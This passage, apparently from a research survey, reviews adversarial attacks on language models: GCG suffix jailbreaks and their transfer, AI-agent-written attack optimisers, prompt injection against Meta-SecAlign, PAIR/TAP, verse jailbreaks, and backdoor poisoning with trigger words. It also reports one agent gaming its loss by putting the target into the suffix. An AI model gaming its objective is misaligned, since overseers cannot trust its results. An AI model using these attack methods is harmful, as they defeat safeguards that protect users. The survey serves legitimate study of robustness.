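| ADC | Continuous | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | Continuous | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| LLS | Gradient-free | 10.76 | 8.66 | 10.51 |
| PRS | Gradient-free | 12.03 | 9.82 | 12.33 |
| GCG, tuned | Coordinate | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
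| I-GCG, tuned | Coordinate | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| v82, written by an AI agent | Continuous | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

The losses appear to be averages per token, since uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's, would give a loss of 11.9. GBDA and the gradient-free methods hardly improve on that.

Only six of the published methods, all of them coordinate searches, beat untuned GCG on average. With tuned settings, GCG matched its best untuned successors, so some of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from better settings. However, the test puts methods designed for jailbreaks at a disadvantage because it removes components such as penalties for refusals, which have no use when the target is random.

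### Optimisers written by AI agents

The v82 method comes from the main experiment in *Claudini*, in which an AI agent writes the attack algorithm. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs, receives the code and results of the 33 methods. It writes a new optimiser, tests it within a fixed compute budget, reads the result and tries again. It did this 100 times, first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and then on Gemma-7B. Random targets have no meaning or pattern to exploit, so a lower loss should reflect a better search.

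The best loss on the Qwen training targets was 0.12. Opus 4.6 reached 2.12 in a comparison run that started with only GCG. A loss of 0.12 per token gives a ten-token target a probability of about 30%, while 2.12 gives it less than one in a billion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. The agents in the comparison runs had internet access, and Opus 4.6 used it to find another published method, so these runs don't show what an agent could invent without published methods to draw on.

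Most of the gains came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings. Version 82, for example, merges two variants of ADC with a gradient-scaling technique that also appears in I-GCG. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting suffix, since a 15-token suffix has room for all ten target tokens. The experimenters told it to stop because this shortcut lowered the loss without improving the search.

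On Llama-2-7B, however, v82 did worse than untuned GCG, even though the agent had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

The optimisers also worked on a different task, prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The attacker added an injection with a 20-token suffix to the untrusted part of the input, and succeeded if the model printed "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. With 10^18 FLOPs per attack, the best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded on 82% of them. On the smaller eight-billion-parameter version, the best agent-written method reached 92%. Agent-written methods also beat the earlier ones against an open-weight safeguard model, which screens messages for other models.

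In all these tests, the attacker had the target model's weights and ran a new search on it. The same algorithm worked on different models, but the tests did not require a suffix found on one model to work on another.

### Transfer to other models

Closed models don't allow such a search, so Zou and colleagues built suffixes on open models and submitted them unchanged to closed ones. They built two on Vicuna and a third on both Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the success rates.

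| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The most striking claims come from the bottom row, which counts a success if any of the three suffixes, or all three strung together, worked. Google's PaLM-2 also had eight chances to answer each time. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of a 500-step run and then declined, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting to the open models.

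Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with three suffixes for each of three groups of source models and tried them on 13 open models. On average, the suffixes did not increase the share of harmful answers from Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes built on the smaller Llama-2 chat model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Transfer to GPT-3.5 replicated, but the suffixes transferred little to GPT-4, though OpenAI may have patched its models in the meantime.

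The most resistant open models had all been through preference training, while several that had only been fine-tuned on examples were vulnerable. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because OpenChat-3.5, which lacked it, also resisted. GCG is also erratic. When Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both Llama-2 chat models together, two of the suffixes drew no harmful answers from either model. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes can't exist.

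One possible reason is the target phrase. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) argues that a fixed phrase forces the model into an unnatural format and wording. Even after GCG had succeeded, the loss on the phrase was well above the 0.04 to 0.24 typical of the model's own output. Much of the search may therefore go into forcing one model to use unnatural wording, and a different wording may be natural for another model.

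More recent attacks still work best on the oldest closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix built on Vicuna succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes collected from three open models and reports a 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests prompt injections on newer models that carry out tasks with tools. When suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B worked on that model, they also worked on larger Qwen models about 22% to 36% of the time. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash for suffixes optimised on several tasks. These results suggest that GCG suffixes transfer within a model family but rarely outside it. All the closed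 models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why the suffixes work

One possible explanation for adversarial suffixes is that they push the model's activations away from a direction linked to refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) calculates this direction by taking the average activation vector for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes it refuse harmful ones less often. The paper's evidence on suffixes is thin, though, because it comes from one suffix tested on one model with 1.8 billion parameters.

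Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the idea with 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models. They define a suffix's push as

push = a·v − a′·v

where a is the model's vector at the end of the request and a′ is the vector once the suffix is added. They then predicted whether a suffix built for one request would work on another. With the other factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. Push was the strongest factor on every model except Vicuna, where it mattered more how closely the request itself aligned with v. Similarity of meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

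This is partly to be expected, because v separates prompts that models tend to refuse from those they answer. A suffix that makes a model comply will probably shift the vector, whatever the mechanism. Ball and colleagues therefore changed the GCG search to favour a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best setting, but fell below the original level when they weighted push heavily. These results weakly support a causal role for push.

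*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) offers a second account, based on attention. The experiments mainly used Gemma 2 2B and 1,200 GCG suffixes, each built for one request. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of 741 requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. Chat software places a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from those markers to the suffix, the attacks consistently failed. They also copied the attention outputs at the markers from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

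To measure the suffix's influence, they took the attention output Y at the last marker and the part of it that comes from the suffix, Y_s, and computed

dominance = (Y_s · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's contribution fell almost to zero. This would also explain the shift away from v, since little information about the harmful request reaches the markers. The model can still answer the request, presumably because the answer's tokens can attend to it directly.

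Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer with the strongest link. The pattern held among attempts that the model refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of compliance. Rewarding attention to the suffix during the search raised the average share of requests a suffix worked on from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma. Scaling down the largest 1% of contributions from the user's input to the markers cut the success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma and to 24% on Llama 3.1. This defence lowered general benchmark scores by about two points or less, but an attacker who knew of it could search for suffixes that avoid it.

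Adversarial suffixes do more than get the model to open with agreement. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an agreeable opening into the model's answer, many suffixes still raised the success rate, and blocking attention to the suffix made most of those attacks fail.

The attention account depends on the position of the optimised tokens. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) put them before the request instead of after it. In successful attacks on a Llama model, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, and only the earlier layers attended more to the optimised tokens. Neither account explains the random-target task, where there is no request to refuse and a string of gibberish can make a model print ten arbitrary tokens.

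## Adding sentences, paraphrasing and changing style

GCG's suffixes are gibberish, and even synonym attacks usually leave a few odd words. An attacker who adds or rewrites whole sentences can produce text that reads normally.

### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph. They used SQuAD, where the paragraphs come from Wikipedia and each answer is a run of words from the paragraph. Their attack, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it:

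1. It changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang prepared one for each of 26 types, and here it is "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
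4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar. Three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent tries each remaining version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that draws the worst answer from the model.

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway", all of its words are right but it has only half of the answer, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Across 16 published models, AddSent lowered the average F1 from 75.4% to 36.4%. A simpler version, which adds a random approved sentence without querying the model, still lowered it to about 47%.

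People did much better than the models. Their F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under AddSent, but only to 89.2% with a randomly chosen sentence. Most of the larger drop comes from scoring the worst of up to five versions, which gives people several chances to make an ordinary mistake. When people answered wrongly, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

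Unlike a synonym attack, a distractor works because the model fails to detect a difference in meaning between two sentences that share many words. One of the models, an ensemble of BiDAF networks, resisted the attack more often when the paragraph repeated the question's exact wording. The question and paragraph shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the cases where the model resisted and 21.0% of the cases where it failed.

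Jia and Liang's AddAny attack drops the requirement that the added text make sense. It uses the model's probabilities to guide a search for ten words, drawn from the question and a list of common words. AddAny lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7% to 6.7%, but its word sequences transferred poorly to other models. Those built against the BiDAF ensemble cut that ensemble's F1 to 2.7%, but Match-LSTM's only to 48.8%. AddSent sentences chosen for the same ensemble lowered Match-LSTM's F1 to 32.7%, close to the 27.3% reached with sentences chosen for Match-LSTM itself.

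Training BiDAF on distractors raised its F1 under AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%, but the retrained model scored only 39.2% when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the distractor at the start of the paragraph. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore varies both the position and the fake answers in its training examples.

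All of these models are older than BERT. The nearest comparison for Transformers comes from entailment. Naik and colleagues (2018) built tests by adding clauses that can't affect the correct label, such as "and true is true". In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran these tests on RoBERTa, a BERT-type model with more pre-training. It got 90.6% of unaltered MNLI pairs right. Accuracy fell to 67.9% with the clause at the end of the hypothesis, and to 61.9% with a similar clause containing "not". Repeating the clause after the premise lowered accuracy only to 88.0%.

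This fits Wallace and colleagues' account of entailment models, which seem to rely on words associated with a label and on the overlap between the two sentences. The clauses were the same for every pair and nobody had searched for damaging ones, so an attacker could probably find more effective ones.

### Paraphrases with a chosen syntax

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) presents the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), which rewrites a sentence to fit a template. The template is the top two levels of a parse tree, the diagram of a sentence's grammar. For "She drove home." it specifies a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

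To learn this, the network needs pairs of sentences that mean the same but differ in structure. Iyyer and colleagues used more than 50 million pairs, which other researchers had made by machine-translating the Czech side of a Czech-English collection into English and pairing the results with the existing English translations. A parser labelled the structure of each sentence. To produce a paraphrase, one network expands the template into a full parse tree, and another generates the sentence, using the tree at each word. A filter then discards paraphrases that share too few word sequences with the original, or whose sentence vectors differ too much from the original's.

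SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labelled the original correctly but mislabelled the paraphrase.

Iyyer and colleagues attacked recurrent network classifiers with paraphrases made from ten templates for each sentence, and counted the attack as successful if any paraphrase changed a correct prediction. It succeeded on 41.8% of sentences from film reviews and 33.8% of entailment pairs, where it rewrote only the first sentence. Machine translation into Czech and back, which mostly changes words and keeps the structure, succeeded on about 20% of each. When crowdworkers labelled a sample of the successful template paraphrases, about 77% still had the original label.

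The control is loose, as only 51.6% of paraphrases matched the requested template. Crowdworkers also judged that 18.3% of a sample weren't paraphrases. The choice of templates doesn't depend on the classifier. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) repeated the attack for comparison, but submitted the paraphrases from all ten templates. It kept the one that scored highest on confusing the classifier and on whether the paraphrase and the original sentence each follow from the other.

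Adding SCPN's paraphrases to the training data reduced the attack's success rate from 41.8% to 31.4% on film reviews and from 33.8% to 19.8% on entailment, with almost no effect on accuracy on unaltered text. The test used the same templates as the training, so paraphrases with other sentence structures might have succeeded more often.

### Rules mined from paraphrases

A paraphrase that fools a model on one sentence may contain a change that fools it on many others. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) turned such changes into search-and-replace rules.

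They first make paraphrases by translating a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English. The translation models assign each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x a probability P(x′|x), but these probabilities aren't comparable between sentences. If a sentence has two equally good versions, each gets a probability of about 0.5. If it has twenty, each gets about 0.05, though they are no worse. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

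S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

In both cases the score is now 1. A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its score is at least 0.0008, a threshold set using crowdworkers' judgements. This threshold allows a paraphrase to be more than a thousand times less probable than the original.

Each paraphrase that changes a correct prediction then yields candidate rules. If "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the simplest rule replaces "What" with "Which". Other rules also match the next word or its part of speech, for example replacing "What" with "Which" before any noun. The method discards rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. This excludes the simplest rule, which would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" A greedy search then repeatedly adds the remaining rule that contributes the most new errors, with more weight on close paraphrases.

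Some of the resulting rules change only one character or word. Doubling the question mark changed 3% of BiDAF's correct answers. Spelling "color" as "colour" changed 2.2% of the correct answers of a model that answers questions about images, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4% of a sentiment classifier's correct labels.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with training in machine learning to write up to ten rules each, then review 20 mined rules and reject any that changed the meaning. The experts' own rules changed 3.0% of correct answers about images and 3.3% of correct sentiment labels, while the mined rules they accepted changed 14.2% and 10.9%. Human review was needed because the experts accepted fewer than nine of the 20 image rules and about 17 of the 20 sentiment rules on average.

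Retraining on text altered by the accepted rules reduced errors on such text from 12.6% to 1.4% for the image model and to 3.4% for the sentiment classifier. None of the models was a Transformer. A rule is attractive to an attacker because it works without further queries, like a universal trigger, but leaves an ordinary sentence.

### Changing the style

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked Transformers by rewriting texts in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They used an existing system called STRAP, whose developers had paraphrased texts in each style into plain English, then trained a separate copy of GPT-2 for each style to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. STRAP changes a text's style by paraphrasing it into plain English and passing the result to the copy trained for the new style.

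The attack submits all five versions to the classifier. If several get a wrong label, it keeps the one whose sentence vector is most similar to the original's. If none does, it generates five new versions with different random choices, up to a limit of 50 queries. In one example, a review calls a film about hell houses "an eye-opener" for people unfamiliar with them. The classifier labelled four of the rewrites positive but the tweet version, which begins "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea", negative.

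The table gives success rates for this attack and for SCPN under the same query limit.

| Task | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Style | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Film reviews | SCPN | 52.8% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| Hate speech | Style | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Hate speech | SCPN | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| News topics | Style | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |
| News topics | SCPN | 33.0% | 30.9% | 51.0% |

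Both attacks are weakest on hate speech. Qi and colleagues suggest that particular abusive words largely determine the label and tend to survive a paraphrase.

The success rates for film reviews are much lower if only rewrites that keep the original sentiment count. Qi and colleagues had annotators compare 200 successful rewrites with the originals, and only 49.5% kept the sentiment. For SCPN, the figure was 43%. If half of the successes against BERT are valid, the real success rate is about 45% rather than 91.5%. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's true label.

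Searching through many rewrites makes this problem worse. Suppose 5% of rewrites accidentally reverse the sentiment, independently of one another. A perfect classifier would change its label on those rewrites and no others. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one such rewrite is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, so the attack's measured success rate would be 92% against a classifier that never made a mistake. The same effect may partly explain why SCPN's validity fell from about 77% in Iyyer and colleagues' test to 43% here. BERT makes fewer mistakes than a recurrent network, so more of the changed labels will be correct.

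### Sentences written by people

People can write adversarial examples without a paraphrasing system. For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues gave crowdworkers a passage of several sentences and a label (entailment, contradiction or neutral) and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the workers saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each success, with a third settling disagreements, and workers earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

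In one example, the passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model classified it as an entailment.

Each of the three rounds targeted a stronger model. The first round targeted BERT, and the second targeted a group of RoBERTa models that had also been trained on the first round's examples. For the third, Nie and colleagues added the second round's examples to the training data. They also added passages from news, fiction, speeches and instructions to the Wikipedia passages used in the earlier rounds. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of the hypotheses in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, while the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

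The test sets contain only confirmed errors. The table gives accuracy on these sets, where random guessing would score 33%. "All data" means SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset and the training examples from all three rounds.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
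| BERT | All data | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | All data | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | All data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, sees only the hypothesis | All data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

That BERT model's score is zero by design, because it was the model workers were trying to fool in the first round. XLNet beat RoBERTa in the second and third rounds but not in the first, probably because the workers had chosen the examples in those two later rounds to fool RoBERTa. A model's score on such a dataset therefore depends partly on how closely it resembles the model people were trying to fool.

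The bottom row shows that, in the last two rounds, RoBERTa did almost as well without the passage as with it, so it got little from comparing the two texts. Training on the new examples still helped, and accuracy on SNLI and MNLI stayed about the same.

These scores are from 2019 models and are little evidence of how current models, which are far larger, would perform. The test questions and answers have been public since then, so a newer model may have been trained on them, and a high score today would be weaker evidence of robustness than it would have been at release.

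### One model rewrites, another scores

A chat model that can paraphrase can also search for jailbreaks. PAIR (Chao et al., 2023) uses two language models, an attacker and a judge, in addition to the target. The attacker receives a goal and writes a request. The target replies, and the judge scores how fully the reply meets the goal. The attacker then uses the reply and the score to write a new version of the request. This repeats until the score is high enough or the attempts run out.

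TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, turns this chain into a tree. At each step, the attacker model writes several versions of the prompt, and the judge discards any that have drifted from the goal before they reach the target. The target replies to the rest, and only the highest-scoring versions go on to the next step. This takes more computation than a single chain, but a poor early choice is less likely to ruin the search.

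Neither method needs the target's weights or probabilities, only its replies, so both work on closed models. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR often succeeds within 20 queries, far fewer than the runs in a GCG search. But each PAIR query takes more compute, because the target has to generate a whole reply and two other models also have to run.

The loop stops at the first reply the judge approves, so its result depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly approves 5% of failed replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 failed attempts is 64%. A separate, stricter judge should therefore check the final reply.

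### Requests in verse

Rewriting attacks don't always need repeated revision. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) turned harmful requests, on topics including cyberattacks and manipulation, into poems and sent each one as a single message to 25 closed and open-weight models. Human-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. Poems that a language model produced from prose requests, following a standard instruction, succeeded about 43% of the time. Both rates were well above those for prose requests, and for some providers' models the rate exceeded 90%.

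Open-weight language models judged the replies, and people labelled a sample to check those judgements. The automatic conversions are better evidence about verse in general, because the hand-written poems were curated and their writers may have chosen wording that was effective for other reasons. But converting a prompt to verse also tends to replace plain terms with metaphors, so either the metre or the metaphors could have made the difference. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier.

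*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) notes that the study was a preprint without peer review. It also links the results to an earlier theory that safety measures fail to recognise harmful intent in styles far from ordinary instructions. Qi and colleagues' classifiers also had difficulty with style, but in their work the rewriting often changed the correct label. A harmful request is still harmful in verse, so the equivalent problem for a jailbreak is whether the reply contains the requested content.

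### How lenient judges inflate success

Many jailbreak papers report success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) argue that these rates are often greatly exaggerated because judges give credit to useless replies.

Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 jailbreak attempts, answers 30 usefully, and in the other 60 agrees to help but gives vague or wrong information. A judge that checks only for refusals would report a success rate of 90%, while one that requires useful information would report 30%. Judges that check for refusals are common because a program can detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as apologies.

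StrongREJECT is a benchmark designed to prevent this. Its requests call for specific harmful information, so that an empty answer is easy to recognise, and its automatic evaluator rates how useful the information in a reply is. Souly and colleagues found that this evaluator agreed with human judgements better than earlier ones, which considerably overstated the success of attacks.

Researchers have found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. This explains much of the inflation in reported attack success, since the rewording that prevents a refusal can lower the quality of the answer. An attack that rarely triggers a refusal may therefore still achieve little.

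The finding is also relevant to the verse study. A model that receives a poem may reply with another poem, or with an answer too figurative to follow. If the judges only decided whether a reply was unsafe, the 62% and 43% could include replies of no practical use. This problem affects the comparison with prose less, because the same judges scored both, but it could still distort the comparison if verse produces more useless answers.

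### Compared with token-level attacks

The table compares the number of queries used by several attacks from this and earlier sections. The counts come from different tasks and models, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Attack | Level | Access needed | Queries or model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Token | Labels and confidences | 166 (short film reviews) |
| BERT-Attack | Token | Labels and confidences | 273 (Yelp) |
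| GCG | Token | Weights | 256,000 |
| AddSent | Sentence | Answers | Up to 5 |
| Style transfer | Sentence | Labels | Up to 50 |
| PAIR | Sentence | Replies | Often under 20 |
| Requests in verse | Sentence | None | 1 |

Sentence-level attacks need fewer queries because most of the work is done without querying the target model. AddSent relies on crowdworkers, SCPN needed millions of sentence pairs for training, and PAIR runs two extra language models. This suits an attacker whose queries are expensive or likely to attract attention. Sentence-level attacks also depend less on the details of one model, as the transfer results for AddSent and AddAny suggest.

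They are also usually more fluent. In a check of 100 successful AddSent distractors, Jia and Liang found seven minor grammatical errors, whereas TextFooler often introduces new ones. But fluent text can still stand out. A film review in the style of the Bible may be grammatical but look very strange on a review site.

An attack can also produce fluent text that no longer fits its original label. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people labelled reviews altered by TextFooler almost as accurately as unaltered ones, but in Qi and colleagues' check, only about half of the style-transfer examples kept their label. The studies used different reviews and asked different questions, but a gap this large is plausible because replacing a few words leaves most of the evidence for the label in place. Distractors avoid this problem by leaving the original text unchanged.

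A filter that measures how improbable a text is will flag most gibberish, such as optimised suffixes, but is unlikely to flag a distractor or a politely reworded request. A service could still detect PAIR from a series of similar requests by one user. A single poem leaves no such series, and a filter that blocked all verse would also block legitimate requests for help with poetry.

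## Poisoned training data with word triggers

The attacks described so far search for an input that misleads a trained model. An attacker who can alter the training data instead chooses the input first, often a rare word, and gets the model to learn a response to it.

### How a model learns a backdoor

If poisoned examples make up a share ε of the training data, the model minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poison(θ)

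where θ stands for the model's weights. L_clean is the average loss on ordinary examples, and L_poison is the average loss on examples that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. The developer doesn't have to do anything unusual, because minimising the average loss over the whole dataset comes to the same thing.

In a toy set of 1,000 reviews, 500 read "superb" and are labeled "positive", and 490 read "dull" and are labeled "negative". The attacker contributes the other ten, which read "dull cf" and are labeled "positive". The classifier has one weight per word and converts the sum s of the weights in a review into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). Suppose training has brought "superb" to +3 and "dull" to −3, while "cf" is still at 0. The table shows the loss per review before and after training raises "cf" to 6.

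| Review and label | Number | Loss with "cf" at 0 | Loss with "cf" at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", positive | 500 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| "dull", negative | 490 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| "dull cf", positive | 10 | 3.049 | 0.049 |
| Average | | 0.079 | 0.049 |

The ten poisoned reviews are 1% of the set but account for 39% of the loss. Raising the weight of "cf" removes nearly all of that loss and doesn't affect the other 990 reviews. Moving the weight of "dull" towards zero would also reduce the loss on the poisoned reviews, but would increase it on 490 clean ones. At a weight of −2, the total loss would fall by 9 on the poisoned reviews and rise by 38 on the clean ones.

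The finished classifier gives "dull" a 5% chance of being positive and "dull cf" a 95% chance. Ordinary test reviews don't contain "cf", so the classifier scores exactly as well on them as one without the backdoor. This works only with a rare trigger. If the attacker had chosen "film", the many negative reviews containing that word would have pulled its weight back down, and any remaining effect would have shown up in normal use.

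One trigger word may not be enough for a strongly worded text. If "tedious" and "clumsy" also have weights of −3, "dull tedious clumsy cf" totals −3 and stays negative, so the attacker has to add a second "cf".

In a Transformer, clean and poisoned examples adjust the same parameters, so a backdoor can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that, if the loss is smooth and the clean model is at its optimum, the damage to clean performance generally grows with ε², where ε is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would then do a hundredth of the damage of poisoning 1%. In their pre-training runs, which measured general damage rather than backdoors, the fitted power of ε was not a whole number, so the result for smooth losses is only a rough guide.

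### Poisoned weights that survive fine-tuning

An attacker can also train the backdoor into a model and publish the weights for others to download. Users will then fine-tune the model on their own clean data, which may erase the backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) looked for weights that would preserve the backdoor through fine-tuning.

Let L_P be the loss on poisoned examples and L_FT the user's fine-tuning loss. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes L_P by approximately

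−η · ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

Suppose that the gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The dot product is −1, so the step raises L_P by 0.1 and weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalise weights at which the two gradients conflict, by minimising

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

In the example, the penalty is λ, and it falls to zero once the dot product is no longer negative. An attacker without the user's data can estimate ∇L_FT from a public dataset for a similar task.

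They combine this with what they call embedding surgery. Before poisoning the model, they find ten words that strongly indicate the target label, such as "great" for positive reviews, and replace the trigger's embedding with the average of those words' embeddings. Fine-tuning barely changes this embedding, because the trigger is a rare word that hardly ever occurs in the user's data.

Kurita and colleagues tested this on BERT with five triggers ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb"). The table gives results on short film reviews after the user's fine-tuning. Attack success is the share of negative reviews that the model labels positive once they contain a trigger. The last two columns come from fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

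| Poisoning method | Attacker's data | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Attack success, higher rate | Clean accuracy, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.2% | 92.9% | 6.3% | 90.9% |
| Plain | Same as user's | 100% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| Penalty | Same as user's | 100% | 93.1% | 50.5% | 90.2% |
| Penalty and surgery | Same as user's | 100% | 92.3% | 63.1% | 90.7% |
| Plain | IMDB | 14.5% | 83.1% | 10.3% | 76.6% |
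| Penalty | IMDB | 99.8% | 92.7% | 29.6% | 89.8% |
| Penalty and surgery | IMDB | 100% | 92.2% | 52.8% | 90.1% |

When the attacker used IMDB reviews, plain poisoning mostly failed and lowered the model's clean accuracy by almost ten points, which a user would probably notice. The penalty fixed both problems. It wasn't needed with Yelp or Amazon reviews, where plain poisoning also succeeded every time. More aggressive fine-tuning weakened every version of the attack but lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned model by two points.

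The full method succeeded at least 96.7% of the time against a detector of offensive posts under the standard settings. Against a spam filter, it got only 57.8% of spam through, even when the attacker had the user's own data and put 30 trigger words in each email. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam contains many strong signals, such as repeated mentions of get-rich-quick schemes, which resembles the problem with "dull tedious clumsy". Plain poisoning got 97.1% through, but only by damaging the filter so much that its score on clean emails fell from 99.0 to 41.0.

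The trigger can also be an ordinary name. With the names of five technology companies as triggers, including Airbnb and Nvidia, the attack made the model classify every negative film review as positive, and clean accuracy was 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to make opinions about itself look favourable.

Later work made the backdoor harder to remove. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning removes backdoors from a model's higher layers, and plants them in the first layers instead. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that instead of publishing a whole model, attackers can distribute a poisoned adapter (a small set of add-on weights), a merger of several models or a compressed copy.

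### Instruction data and human preferences

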